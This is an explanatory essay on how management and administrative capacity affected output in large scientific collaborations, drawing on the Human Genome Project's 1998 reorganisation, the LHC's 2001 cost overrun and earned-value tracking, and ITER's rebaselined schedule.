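# How administrative and management capacity shaped output in large scientific collaborations

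## What management capacity is and how its effect on science can be judged

Some scientific questions need more money, equipment or people than any one laboratory has. To tackle them, universities, laboratories and agencies form collaborations, in which they carry out one scientific project together but remain legally separate. The largest collaborations last for decades, cost billions and involve thousands of people. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes several forms, including collaborations that depend on one large facility, sets of national facilities that coordinate their work, and networks of scientists who pool their data.

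Management capacity is the people, authority and procedures with which a project sets goals, divides work, settles disputes, watches spending, makes the parts fit, checks results and changes course. Someone has to do this work whatever form the collaboration takes. The Academy warns that international projects can suffer significant setbacks when partners don't clearly understand the goals and their own responsibilities. This is plausible, but the Academy cites only two press articles about brain-research projects to support it. It is harder to determine how much a project's output depends on its management, and on which part of the management. Much of the evidence comes from three very large projects.

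### Three large projects

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, produced the first sequence of the human genome, the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Researchers at 20 universities and research centres in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and China did the sequencing, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, paid for the US share. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, and the Medical Research Council opened a sequencing centre in 1993, according to the National Academies' *Large-Scale Biomedical Science*. The total cost is usually given as $3 billion, which was also the original estimate, but NHGRI concedes that precise accounting was difficult.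 The yearly US totals in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to about $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003, excluding foreign funding.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre circular tunnel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It makes protons collide at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study the particles that come out. CERN's governing Council approved it in December 1994, and construction lasted from 1996 to 2008. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* puts CERN's spending on materials at 4,332 million Swiss francs, and CERN puts the total at 6,510 million when its own staff are included. Japan, the United States, India and other non-member states also contributed. Nine experiments record the collisions, and the largest are ATLAS and CMS. Each experiment is a separately funded collaboration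 in which CERN is only one member.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. It has been under construction since 2010 and has not yet produced a plasma, the extremely hot gas in which atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. Its central device, a tokamak, uses magnets to hold the plasma in a ring. According to ITER's *FAQs*, the goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a ratio of ten. The record for a magnetic device is 0.67. The European Union bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States bear 9.1 percent each. According to the ITER organization, nine-tenths of this comes as in-kind contributions, meaning that members deliver components or work instead of money. The 2001 design was estimated to cost €5 billion. Later estimates put construction at around €13 billion, and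 the 2016 schedule added €4 billion.

### Capacity and burden

ITER also offers a clear example of management capacity, because people with the authority to change the project's course did so. By 2024, the pandemic and faulty components had made the existing plan unachievable. The central organisation and the members' agencies drew up a new plan to skip an early, low-power first plasma and start later with a more complete machine, and the ITER Council approved it.

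Administrative capacity, by contrast, is the staff and systems that handle hiring, money, contracts, purchasing, compliance and records. ITER's members deliver their in-kind contributions under about 140 agreements called Procurement Arrangements. Each sets out technical specifications and has a value in a special currency, the ITER Unit of Account, worth €2,132.05 in 2025. When a member completes a component, ITER credits the value to that member's account. The people who write and value these agreements and keep the accounts do not need to decide how the reactor is designed. Laboratories of this size have many administrative offices. CERN (2023) lists, among others, a legal service, an internal audit office, a unit that supports its Council and an ombud.

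Administrative burden is the time researchers themselves spend on administrative work, such as a physicist filling in purchase forms every Thursday afternoon. Bentley (2021), in *Productivity Curve and Social Network Analysis in Science Megaproject Management*, studied staff at a European science facility. The study linked their inefficiency to surplus middle-management posts, which brought more bureaucracy and a loss of about 10 percent of the annual salary budget. That figure covers only this facility and does not separate out the hours researchers lost to paperwork.

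The distinction matters because administrative capacity can either reduce or increase the burden on scientists. For example, a purchasing officer may handle a physicist's forms or require new ones.

### Six functions

"Better management" is too vague to test. It helps to break capacity into the jobs it does:

- Authority to decide: the power to move money, stop a line of work or settle a dispute, and have the member institutions comply. This is awkward in a collaboration, since the members are legally separate and answer to their own funders.
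- Division of work: who makes what. ITER's vacuum vessel consists of nine steel sectors. South Korea originally had two of them to build, and a 2016 agreement gave it two more that had been Europe's, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports.
- Tracking of cost and progress: comparing what has happened with the baseline, the approved scope, schedule and cost. A baseline normally includes contingency, which is money or time held back for risks that may materialise.
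- Joining of parts: making separate people's work fit together. The time, money and delay this takes is the coordination cost. ITER attributes part of its rising budget to the growth from four members to seven, which created many more interfaces within the design.
- Checking of results: finding the faults in data, components or papers before anyone relies on them. In November 2022 ITER reported defects in its thermal shield and vessel sectors, and extensive repairs followed.
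- Support for researchers: help with planning, progress and problem solving. A person who gives such help, without necessarily directing the science, is a research manager.

A project can be strong in one function and weak in another. In *The organization of scientific collaborations*, Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum (2002) sorted collaborations into four types and found that leadership was less centralised and rules were less formal where scientists depended more on each other to gather data, analyse it and communicate results. So a project can join its parts well without a powerful director, and the number of managers or rule books is a poor measure of how well it performs the six functions.

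### What counts as output

Output is the data, instruments, results and papers that a project delivers. One can judge it by amount, quality, time and cost, but the right measure depends on the project's purpose.

The Human Genome Project had to deliver a sequence, and coverage alone is a poor measure of how much that sequence improved between the draft of June 2000 and the final version of April 2003. Coverage rose only from 90 to 92 percent of the genome, but the number of gaps fell from more than 150,000 to fewer than 400, and accuracy improved. The project finished two years ahead of its 2005 target. A different consortium filled in the remaining gaps only in 2022.

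The LHC's output is a working machine, and its performance is measured by the collisions it produces. CERN counts these as integrated luminosity, in inverse femtobarns, each of which corresponds to around 100 million million collisions. Protons first went round the ring on 10 September 2008. Little more than a week later, a bad electrical joint between two magnets wrecked part of the machine, so the finished collider produced no collisions for fourteen months, until 23 November 2009. The experiments' output is findings and papers, the most famous being the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

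ITER is still installing components, so its managers report progress as earned value, the budgeted cost of the work completed by a given date. Two ratios are calculated from it.

Schedule Performance Index (SPI) = earned value ÷ budgeted cost of the work planned by that date

Cost Performance Index (CPI) = earned value ÷ actual cost of the work completed

Suppose a project planned to finish €100 million worth of work by December, finished €90 million worth, and spent €120 million doing it. Its schedule performance index (SPI) is 0.9 and its cost performance index (CPI) is 0.75, so it is behind schedule and over budget. ITER (2025) announced that both of its indices were above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025. ITER (2026) again praised the project's execution but didn't give the indices. In July 2026, the sixth of nine core modules was installed almost six months ahead of schedule.

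That schedule, however, is the one the Council approved in 2024. It puts full magnetic energy in 2036, three years later than the 2016 plan did, and operation with the intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2039, four years later. The original date for a first plasma was 2018. ITER is therefore ahead of its current plan but many years behind its original one. Adopting a new baseline resets the indices but does not make the scientific work happen any sooner.

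Being on time and on budget is only a partial measure of scientific productivity, since a project can meet its budget by delivering less than it promised. The OECD's *Reference Framework for Assessing the Scientific and Socio-Economic Impact of Research Infrastructures* (2019) distinguishes performance (the efficient use of resources) from impact (a facility's transformative effect). It treats numerical indicators as a partial view and warns against using the framework to compare facilities directly, even similar ones. There is no common scale for comparing a genome sequence with a collider, so it makes more sense to ask, within each project, whether a change in management affected the output the project was set up to deliver.

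### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Management's effect on the LHC is hard to judge because nobody built a second LHC under different managers. The closest substitute is to compare similar projects. Eggleton (2020), in *Tailoring Leadership to the Phase-Specific Needs of Large Scale Research Infrastructures*, used archives and interviews to compare the LHC with the Tevatron, an American accelerator. But the two machines belong to different laboratories with different funders, and two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered. Research on bridges and airports does not fill the gap either because, as Eggleton notes, standard project methods are of questionable use where the technology itself is highly uncertain.

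The choice of cases causes a further bias. Famous successes attract historians, and their participants are happy to talk. NHGRI, which led the American side of the Human Genome Project, calls the project "large, well-organized, and highly collaborative". It may have been well organised, but if failed projects were organised just as well, organisation cannot explain its success, and a reader who sees only successes cannot tell whether they were. Particle physics gets much of this attention, and Chompalov and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from its organisation to scientific collaborations in general is unjustified.

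Reforms also tend to coincide with other changes that affect output. By October 1997, halfway through its planned 15 years, the genome project had finished 3 percent of the sequence. In May 1998 its American leader, Francis Collins, redirected most of the available funds to three centres. That same month, the Wellcome Trust announced that it would double its support, and the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. New machines that cut sequencing time by 60 percent also reached laboratories that year. Total US funding rose from $266.8 million in 1997 to $437 million in 2003. The project sped up after the 1998 changes. Concentrating the work may well have helped, but a comparison of the years before and after 1998 cannot separate its effect from those of more money, faster machines and competition from Celera.

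Funders tend to commission outside reviews once trouble is visible, as with the management assessment of ITER, so the reviewers know that the project is late before they interview anyone. If they are asked to assess management, they will probably find faults in it, whether or not these caused the delay. A project reviewed at its worst moment will also often look better a few years later, whatever anyone does.

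Favourable reviews can mislead as well. In May 2016 the US Department of Energy told Congress that ITER's management and performance had "improved substantially", and in June 2017 the European Commission expressed confidence that the project was back on track. The project nevertheless failed to keep to its 2016 schedule. The pandemic was part of the reason, so the reviewers may have judged the management correctly but been wrong about what it would deliver.

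### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

Participants' recollections are the weakest evidence for cause and effect, because people remember a project with its outcome in mind and many have a reputation at stake. Recollections are still valuable for learning how a decision came about, since they are often the only source.

Independent reviews deserve more trust, because the reviewers read documents, question several sides and have less to defend. But their conclusions about causes are still mostly judgements rather than measurements.

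Before-and-after comparisons are better still when they rest on recorded output, such as the amount of sequence finished or the dates on which components arrived. Other changes at the same time may also explain the difference, so these comparisons are most convincing when little else changed or when output shifted in the particular place where the reform applied.

Statistical studies of many collaborations rank highest of the four kinds of evidence, since they include comparison cases and can allow for differences in size or funding. One example is Cummings and Kiesler's survey of 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation, whose abstract appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) describes another, a follow-up to the four-type classification, which found that some degree of formal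 organisation and management was associated with greater success in all four types of collaboration, even the least hierarchical.

One weakness of these studies is that the answers often come from the team members. The National Research Council's *Science of Science and Innovation Policy* (2014) records the view of Susannah Paletz, who studies teams, that research on how teams work has relied mainly on such self-reports and that "we don't really understand what the teams are actually doing". Members who feel their team is well run may rate its results more generously. An association between good management and success across projects can also arise because successful teams find it easier to attract good managers.

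Experiments would provide stronger evidence of how management affects science. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) urges funders to pay for studies that follow teams in real time, partly to make rigorous experiments possible. Such experiments could work with a few dozen university teams, but no funder will assign the management of a collider at random. Evidence on the largest projects will therefore still consist mostly of recollections, reviews and comparisons over time.

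## Concentrating work and authority in the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project allows a comparison over time because its leaders reorganised it partway through. In the early 1990s it was a loose consortium. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, led it because it had the most money and the most famous director, James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. But the Department of Energy had started its own genome programme in 1986, two years before NIH set up a genome office, and it kept control of its national laboratories. The Wellcome Trust, which joined later, answered to neither agency. *Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright 2002) describes NIH's control over its own university centres as nominal. NIH had no direct control over its partners' centres.

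In 1991 NIH spread its genome funding across about 175 projects, which received an average of $312,000 a year, and its largest centre had a budget of $4 million, according to the National Academies' *Models of Large-Scale Science*. Each centre kept its own procedures and quality controls. The work was spread out because nobody yet knew which techniques would work, and because a National Research Council committee had explicitly opposed giving the job to one or a few large centres in 1988. Spreading the grants also gave many members of Congress a stake in the project. NIH's only real control over the centres was funding. They had to compete for grants, with other scientists reviewing the proposals, and could later lose them.

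### The Bermuda rules

By 1996 the project was moving from mapping, which fixes landmarks along the chromosomes, to sequencing, which reads the letters between them. Centres in different countries could now easily sequence the same stretch, or claim a promising stretch and leave it unsequenced. That February, the Wellcome Trust invited about 50 scientists and administrators to Bermuda to agree on a common approach. The two most influential were John Sulston, who ran the Trust's sequencing laboratory, the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston, who ran the one at Washington University in St Louis. They had worked together for years on the genome of a small worm, and *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* recalls their concern that human geneticists cooperated far less than worm biologists.

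The meeting adopted their proposal. Centres would put any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters online automatically, preferably every day, and would send finished sequence to the public databases at once. The previous American rule had allowed six months. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the idea to the worm biologists, who shared data early to avoid duplicate work and catch mistakes. Journals published too slowly for partners to plan their work around them. In human genetics, another motive was that early release made it hard for anyone to patent a gene whose function they did not know.

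Besides releasing data daily, centres registered the regions they planned to sequence on a shared website so that others could avoid them. From 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before. The annual meetings compared what each centre had promised with what it had delivered, and Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, later described the pressure as "punishment by public humiliation". NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, wrote rapid release into their grant conditions. China's entry in 1999 depended on its funders accepting the rules. No one could order a centre in Tokyo or Berlin to sequence a given region, but everyone could see what it had done, and the two largest funders could refuse to pay centres that kept data back.

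Some leading scientists disliked the rules. Maynard Olson, who headed the centre at the University of Washington, boycotted the meeting. He thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine had been running properly. Craig Venter, later the head of Celera, and his colleague Mark Adams objected to imposing daily release on every laboratory. Compliance was patchy. Some centres were still releasing data only quarterly in 1997, and even Sulston's and Waterston's laboratories sometimes missed the daily standard. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the project seldom, if ever, needed daily release to reach its goals. Coordination therefore probably depended much more on fairly quick release combined with the register of claims than on the 24-hour deadline.

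### Checking the sequence

Open data also let the centres check one another. The 1997 meeting set the standard for finished sequence at no more than one error in 10,000 letters. To test whether a centre met it, two others would each reassemble the same raw data from that centre and compare the result with the sequence it had deposited. The organisers hoped that the two checkers would compete to find errors. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003), in *The Human Genome Project*, found the results reassuring. The three ran the project for NIH, the Wellcome Trust and the Department of Energy, so they are well informed but not neutral. They also describe how eight scientists from the centres took responsibility for the finished chromosomes, including justifying about 27,000 joins between fragments.

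A later check gives firmer evidence. *Genome assembly forensics* (Phillippy, Schatz and Pop, 2008) cites a 2004 finding of one wrong letter per 73,000 in finished human sequence, about seven times better than the standard required. The same check found one larger assembly error per 2.6 million letters. A limit on wrong letters does not prevent these errors, because a centre can still join correct pieces in the wrong order. At that rate, a genome of three billion letters would contain more than a thousand such errors, some of which left out or rearranged long stretches.

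### From sixteen centres to five

The reorganisation usually dated to 1998 began with pilot projects. In January 1996 NIH announced grants for sequencing human DNA to several American groups, including those at Washington University, Baylor College of Medicine in Houston and the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts. The grants ran for two years, and a third year depended on performance. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson in 1993, could therefore compare groups doing the same job before choosing between them. In December 1997, five months before Venter announced Celera, Collins told some of the directors that the project needed closer coordination to speed up.

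Sulston and Waterston had been urging Collins to go faster since the mid-1990s and were willing to accept 99.9 percent accuracy instead of 99.99. Collins had held back, partly because many participants opposed the change. After Venter's announcement, he proposed an interim goal of a rough draft covering 90 percent of the genome by the end of 2001, with the finished sequence to follow. The compromise became easier to defend that summer, when half a dozen laboratories compared draft with finished sequence and found that they could answer most of their scientific questions with the draft, although it was harder to work with.

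Collins redirected NIH's money to three centres, Washington University, Baylor and the Whitehead Institute. Together with the Sanger Centre and the Joint Genome Institute, in which the Department of Energy had combined the work of three national laboratories, they became known as the G5. These five did about 85 percent of the sequencing, and the other eleven main centres did the rest. Agreement became easier to reach, if only because there were ten pairs of directors among the five centres, compared with 120 among all sixteen.

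The tightest deadline came from a meeting in Houston in February 1999. Collins (2001), in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning*, recalls that he arrived with an estimate. Once they had expanded, the five centres might produce up to 36 million reads a year, a read being one short run of letters from a machine. He assumed 500 letters per read and a success rate of 75 percent:

36 million × 500 × 0.75 = 13.5 billion letters a year

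A year at full production would yield 4.5 times the length of the genome, enough for a usable draft, which needs four to five readings of each letter on average. Collins proposed to finish the draft in the spring of 2000, 18 months earlier than planned. The directors argued for most of the day before agreeing. Some of them would have to raise output tenfold within months, and earlier attempts to do more than double or triple it in a year had nearly always failed.

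From then on the directors spoke every Friday at 11 a.m. They had recently been competing for the same grants, and the first calls were prickly. In part of each call, as in a laboratory meeting, one centre presented a new technique that the others could copy. Every month the group reviewed each centre's production and quality in detail. Members also shared their work almost as they did it, so that mistakes made in haste would be found. At NIH, Collins's staff charted milestones and tracked how much sequence each centre had deposited. During the finishing stage they were ready to move work away from a centre that fell behind, but they never had to.

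The consortium also began to select, track and distribute DNA fragments centrally, whereas centres had previously chosen the fragments for their own regions. It used a map of the whole genome, which Waterston's group had to complete much sooner than it had expected. All sixteen centres met in May and September 1999 to divide the genome among themselves, so that no region went uncovered and few were sequenced twice.

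Doctoral students had done much of the early sequencing and found it tedious. The large centres now hired scores of technicians to work alongside them. At Washington University, 200 people worked in shifts that covered 19 hours a day. Sulston recalled that "at first everyone did everything" at the Sanger Centre, until he found it faster and more accurate to give different jobs to people with different skills.

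Collins concentrated the work more successfully than he did the authority over it. In 1999 the Department of Energy considered a deal for Celera to help sequence the three chromosomes assigned to the department. NIH could object but could not forbid it. The Wellcome Trust took the matter to the British science minister, who raised it with President Clinton's science adviser, and the department eventually dropped the idea. In March 2000 the Trust gave the press a confidential letter from Collins and his colleagues to Celera, and Collins had to deny any part in the leak.

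### Output and cost

Progress was rapid after the reorganisation. The figures below come from the National Academies, Lambright and Collins, except the last row, which is from Maher's *A Flood in Genomics* (2001).

| Date | Human sequence |
|---|---|
| October 1997 | 3 percent finished |
| May 1998 | 4 percent completed |
| February 1999 | under 15 percent sequenced |
| November 1999 | 1 billion letters in public databases |
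| March 2000 | 2 billion letters in public databases |
| June 2000 | about 90 percent, at least in draft |
| Late 2001 | 55 percent finished, 42 percent in draft |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. The jump from 4 to 90 percent is partly a change of standard, from finished sequence to draft. Finished sequence alone rose from 3 to 55 percent in about four years, which is still a large acceleration. (The percentages for late 2001 presumably leave out the parts of the genome that nobody could then sequence.)

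Production rates also rose. In 1996 the Sanger Centre, one of the largest sequencing centres, planned to increase its output from 20 million letters a year to 100 million within three years. By January 2000 all the centres together were reading 1,000 letters a second, or 86 million a day, though these were raw letters and each position has to be read several times. The biologist Walter Gilbert estimated in 1986 that sequencing would cost about $1 a letter. The project later set a goal of producing 500 million finished letters a year at 25 cents each. By November 2002 it could produce about 1.4 billion a year at around 9 cents each.

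By the end of 1997, American budgets for the Human Genome Project totaled about $1.55 billion, but very little of this had gone into sequencing human DNA. It had paid for maps, new technology, computer methods, studies of ethics and law, and the genomes of simpler organisms such as yeast and a roundworm. NIH's pilot grants for human sequencing only started in April 1996. Critics in 1998 could say that the project had spent $1 billion and completed 4 percent of the genome, which works out to more than $8 a letter. That figure is misleading because it counts all this other work as the cost of sequencing, even though it understates the total spending.

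This also weakens the case for the reorganisation. The project moved from mostly preparation to mostly production around 1998, so output would have risen steeply then under almost any competent management. The reorganisation should be judged by how much more output rose because of what Collins did.

### Machines, money and Celera

The new sequencing machines are the most likely main cause of the increase in output. The ABI PRISM 3700, made by Applied Biosystems, produced sequence about eight times as fast as the older machines and needed 15 minutes of a technician's attention a day instead of eight hours. Collins was asking some centres for a tenfold increase, and the machine's speed would supply most of that. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* argues that the work would have taken many more years without such machines.

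The sequencing machines worked badly during their first months in the centres, which also had serious trouble keeping them supplied with mapped fragments. By September 1999 the consortium was well behind the schedule it had set in May. Collins attributes the recovery later that year to planning. He has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because a fast machine is of little use if the laboratory cannot prepare enough DNA for it. The need to prepare so much DNA is also the best technical argument for large centres, which could afford to build a production line around the machines.

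Funding increased substantially, but by much less than output, so new money explains only part of the growth. Total American funding rose by 35 percent between 1997 and 2000. The Wellcome Trust doubled its support for the Sanger Centre to $330 million, and the centre took on a third of the genome. The larger change was in how the money was spent, since Collins stopped most of the mapping and put the funds into sequencing. That management decision did not require him to favour five centres, because he could have moved the same money from mapping to sequencing at all sixteen.

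Celera's role is the most disputed. Collins concedes that competition gave the centres an additional incentive, but he rejects the idea that they had been relaxed before or that the advances would not have come without it. The pilot projects and the December 1997 meeting support him, since both came before Celera. The timetable is evidence against him. Until May 1998 the goal was a complete sequence in 2005, but within a year of Venter's announcement it was a draft by the spring of 2000. Lambright doubts that, without a sense of crisis, Collins could have imposed a crash programme on NIH, where scientists were used to proposing their own research. On this view, competition gave Collins the authority to carry out changes he was already considering. But as the leaders moved the deadline forward in response, they settled for a less complete draft.

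Celera had one site, one chain of command and about 300 of the new machines, yet the public project, an alliance of five centres that nobody could command, announced its draft on the same day. According to Lambright, the two spent about the same amount on their drafts between 1998 and 2001. They are not closely comparable, though, because Celera started later, never promised a finished version and could use the public project's data, which appeared online every day. Leaders of the public project argued that Celera could not have assembled a good sequence without those data.

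Management therefore deserves some of the credit, for turning fast machines into a coordinated production effort and for moving money to the right task at the right time. No one knows how much the cut from sixteen centres to five contributed, because the other eleven never had the same machines, money and deadline.

### Explanations and objections

Lambright, a political scientist who interviewed Collins and Venter, names five factors behind the project's success: a clear goal, a flexible organisation, political support, competition and leadership. He ranks leadership first because it made use of the other four. His evidence for flexibility is good, since the scattered consortium suited a time when nobody knew which method would work, and the concentrated one suited a race to a known target. His ranking of leadership is harder to accept because it rests on a single successful case, especially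 as political support and competition came largely from outside the project.

The project's leaders emphasize different factors. In *Twenty-five years of big biology*, Green, Watson and Collins (2015) stress partnerships, data sharing, new technology, attention to the social effects of research, and bold, revisable goals with explicit milestones. They also admit that the project planned its data analysis too late. It became clear only near the end how hard it would be to join thousands of separately assembled segments by computer, though a small group of specialists then solved the problem in a matter of months. The consortium had monitored production closely, with weekly calls and monthly reviews, but had neglected this final assembly step.

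Sydney Brenner, who had founded the worm research in Cambridge and was an early advocate of sequencing the human genome, objected to centralisation. He complained that once the initiative became a managed project, it was "a bit like Stalinist Russia", where anyone who was not a supporter counted as an enemy. Other scientists who felt excluded were angry at first, but private meetings with Collins and a shared fear of having to pay Celera for access to the genome brought most of them round. Collins and colleagues deny that the project was commanded from above and describe its decisions as deliberately "bottom-up", with advice from hundreds of scientists.

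Both descriptions fit part of the project. The five directors argued with Collins for a day in Houston and could have turned him down, while the other centres received a plan to endorse. Collins compared the five to the UN Security Council and the sixteen to its General Assembly. He reports that the sixteen endorsed the faster schedule enthusiastically, but he had also decided which American university centres would get most of the money.

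In 1994, NIH refused to fund a proposal by Venter, then at a non-profit institute, to sequence a bacterium by the "shotgun" method, on the grounds that the method would not work well. His team planned to skip the slow mapping stage, break the whole genome into random pieces, sequence them and have a computer reassemble them by matching their overlaps. The team went ahead anyway and in May 1995, after 13 months, announced the first complete genome of a free-living organism, 1.8 million letters long.

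Lambright thinks the research establishment was wrong to take so long to treat Venter seriously, and he wonders whether the reviewers were judging the method or Venter himself. Sceptics replied that success with a bacterium proved little about the human genome, which is far larger and full of repeated sequences that a computer can easily put in the wrong place. At the Bermuda meeting in 1996, most of the audience dismissed a proposal to use the method on human DNA. Collins later took the quality of the public draft as strong support for the decision to keep to the map. Issues in Science and Technology holds that both strategies worked and that together they delivered the genome sooner than either would have alone.

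More central authority would not have saved the 1994 proposal, because Collins sided with the reviewers and kept the project on its existing course after the bacterium was sequenced. Concentration can make this kind of mistake worse, since a director who controls most of the money commits most of the project to one method. The shotgun method was tried on the human genome only because a private company paid for it.

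## Tracking cost and progress on the Large Hadron Collider

The genome centres could all measure their progress in letters of DNA. CERN was building magnets, refrigeration plants, power supplies and underground halls for the LHC, and the only unit common to all of them was money. But CERN discovered in 2001 that spending is a poor measure of work done.

In September of that year, a review of the remaining costs showed that CERN would need another 850 million Swiss francs for the collider and its experiments. Maiani (2002), in *Changing the culture of big science*, put this at 18 percent of the cost of materials. Luciano Maiani, then CERN's director-general, didn't consider that excessive for such a complex machine, since the laboratory's previous collider, LEP, had overrun by a similar percentage. But the LHC cost three times as much as LEP, so a similar percentage meant a much larger sum.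 Maiani concluded that a big project should set its contingency as a sum of money rather than a percentage.

### The External Review Committee

In December 2001 CERN's Council appointed an External Review Committee under Robert Aymar, then the director of ITER. The committee worked for five months and heard from staff at every level. According to CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002), it considered the collider technically sound and traced the crisis to "serious weaknesses" in cost awareness and control, contract management and financial reporting. It blamed the laboratory's managers and praised the staff.

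Aymar named two root causes in an interview for CERN Bulletin's *A view from outside* (2002). Staff had wanted the physics and technology to be as perfect as possible and had given little thought to cost. From 1996 onwards, CERN had also not given the LHC the priority it needed, because LEP and other programmes were going well.

Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) reports that CERN had also left staff salaries out of its cost calculations. This distorted decisions about whether to make a component or buy it. Suppose a component needs 2 million francs of materials and 3 million of staff time, and a company offers to make it for 4 million. With salaries left out, CERN appears to save 2 million by making the component itself, but it actually spends 1 million more.

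The committee already knew about the overrun when it began its review, so its judgments probably reflect some hindsight. Its findings on financial control are still credible because CERN's management conceded them. Maiani wrote that CERN had failed to realise that a project of this size needed new monitoring and control at every level of the laboratory.

Poor control may not have caused the whole overrun. CERN had approved the LHC under the strictest financial conditions in its history, and its member states cut its budget in 1996. If the original budget was too low, CERN would have seen the shortfall years earlier with better accounts, but would still have had to find the money.

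### Late and apparently under budget

In *Project Management at CERN*, Pierre Bonnal (2015), a CERN engineer who worked on the later control system, faults the old one for not linking costs, which the project administrator tracked, to the schedule, which the technical coordinator tracked. He recalls that the coordinator reported that the project was behind schedule while the administrator reported that it was "under-running", or spending less than planned.

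A project that falls behind schedule has fewer bills to pay, so anyone who sees only the accounts can mistake the delay for savings. The managers of the Large Hadron Collider could not show that they would finish within the budget, and CERN's member states asked them to set up a proper system for controlling cost and progress.

The committee recommended earned value, the method that ITER now uses. *Earned Value Management* (Ferguson and Kissler, 2002) traces the method to the US Department of Defense in 1967. The table applies it to an imaginary project halfway through its schedule and includes a forecast of the final cost. Amounts are in millions of francs.

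| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Budgeted cost of all the work | 100 |
| Planned value | Budgeted cost of the work due by now | 50 |
| Earned value | Budgeted cost of the work completed by now | 40 |
| Actual cost | Money spent on the completed work | 45 |
| SPI | Earned value ÷ planned value | 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80 |
| CPI | Earned value ÷ actual cost | 40 ÷ 45 = 0.89 |
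| Forecast of final cost | Total budget ÷ CPI | 100 ÷ (40 ÷ 45) = 112.5 |

The project has completed four-fifths of the work due and spent 45 million on it, 5 million more than that work should have cost. If we compared only the 45 million spent with the 50 million planned, the project would appear to be 5 million under budget. If it continues like this, it will overrun by 12.5 million.

The forecast is accurate only if the remaining work overruns at the same rate. If the extra 5 million came from a single accident and the remaining 60 million of work is done on budget, the final cost will be 105 million. A manager therefore has to know why the CPI is low before relying on the forecast.

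The SPI has a different weakness. A finished project has completed all its planned work, so its earned value equals its planned value and its SPI is 1, even if it finished three years late. The index is also calculated in money, so a delay to something cheap may barely change it. A collider project could receive hundreds of expensive magnets early and still be unable to install them because one pipe is missing. Managers therefore also need a schedule that shows which tasks depend on which.

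American laboratories were already using earned value for their share of the LHC. In June 2002, the month Aymar's committee presented its report, DOE/NSF's *Mini-Review Report on the U.S. LHC Accelerator Project* (2002) put that $110 million share at 75 percent complete against a planned 81 percent, which gives a schedule performance index (SPI) of about 0.93.

### Counting magnets instead of percentages

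CERN introduced its own system in 2003. Bonnal, de Jonghe and Ferguson (2006), in *A deliverable-oriented EVM system suited to a large-scale project*, explain that it was meant to distinguish cost differences caused by overruns from those caused by delays. It took actual costs from the laboratory's accounts and was connected to the contract and personnel databases. The engineers in charge of each activity planned it and reported its progress, using spreadsheets linked to the central database. Because every group's activities were in one place, managers could spot work that two groups had both planned or that no group had planned.

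Earned value depends on accurate reports of completed work, and engineers tend to be optimistic about unfinished tasks. Bonnal describes a "90%-syndrome", in which an activity reaches 90 percent on time but months later is stuck at 95 percent. CERN therefore counted deliverables. Anyone can check a report that 10 of 20 magnets have arrived, whereas "50 percent complete" is a matter of opinion. Many supply contracts already tied payments to deliveries, so for this work CERN had dates and quantities that didn't depend on estimates.

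For in-kind contributions, CERN set the actual cost equal to the earned value. This was convenient, and Bonnal thinks it worked well. But it gave every donated component a cost performance index of 1, however much the partner laboratory spent on it, so CERN's figures did not show the partners' overruns.

Bonnal acknowledges the system's faults in an earlier talk with the same title, *Project Management at CERN* (2011). The system started after CERN had spent about 1 billion francs. It contained more than 12,000 activities, which ranged in value from a few thousand francs to several million and in length from a few weeks to several months. CERN divided the work differently in its contracts, schedules and accounts, which made totals hard to combine. The system was also weakly linked to the network of dependent tasks, and the project had no management reserve or general risk register.

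Engineers also planned too optimistically so they could obtain budget, because carrying unspent money into the next year was easier than asking for more. Better software would not remove this incentive. The unrealistic planned values make a project look late even when the work is proceeding at a reasonable pace.

Bonnal recommends fewer than 500 activities for a future project, each with one person responsible. Four-fifths of them should each be worth between 0.2 and 2 percent of the total budget, or 2 million to 20 million francs for a project of 1 billion. Engineers spend their time on reporting when activities are much smaller, and a delay can stay hidden for too long when they are much larger.

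Bonnal credits the system with making staff more conscious of costs and restoring the member states' confidence. Both claims are plausible, but he helped to design the system. In 2002 CERN planned to start the collider in 2007, but the first protons did not go round until September 2008. Work on the line that distributes liquid helium to the magnets stopped from July to November 2004, which disrupted the installation that followed. No one can say how late the LHC would have been under the old system, so the evidence that earned value improved reporting is much stronger than the evidence that it saved time or money.

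Tracking progress could not have prevented the accident of September 2008, because an electrical splice between two magnets counts as complete once someone has made it, whether or not it is sound. Finding bad splices requires checking, and Lebrun and Taylor (2017), in *Managing the Laboratory and Large Projects*, write that the design review had missed the splices' inherent weakness. They regard reviews as essential but warn that reviews can dilute responsibility, since project leaders may be less careful when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

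### The cost to other research

CERN covered the overrun mostly by taking money and people from its other work. In June 2002 the Council discussed the management's plans to move 500 million francs and staff to the LHC (CERN, 2002). CERN also stretched the payments to 2010 and postponed the collider's start by two years, a postponement Physics Today attributes to delays in industry.

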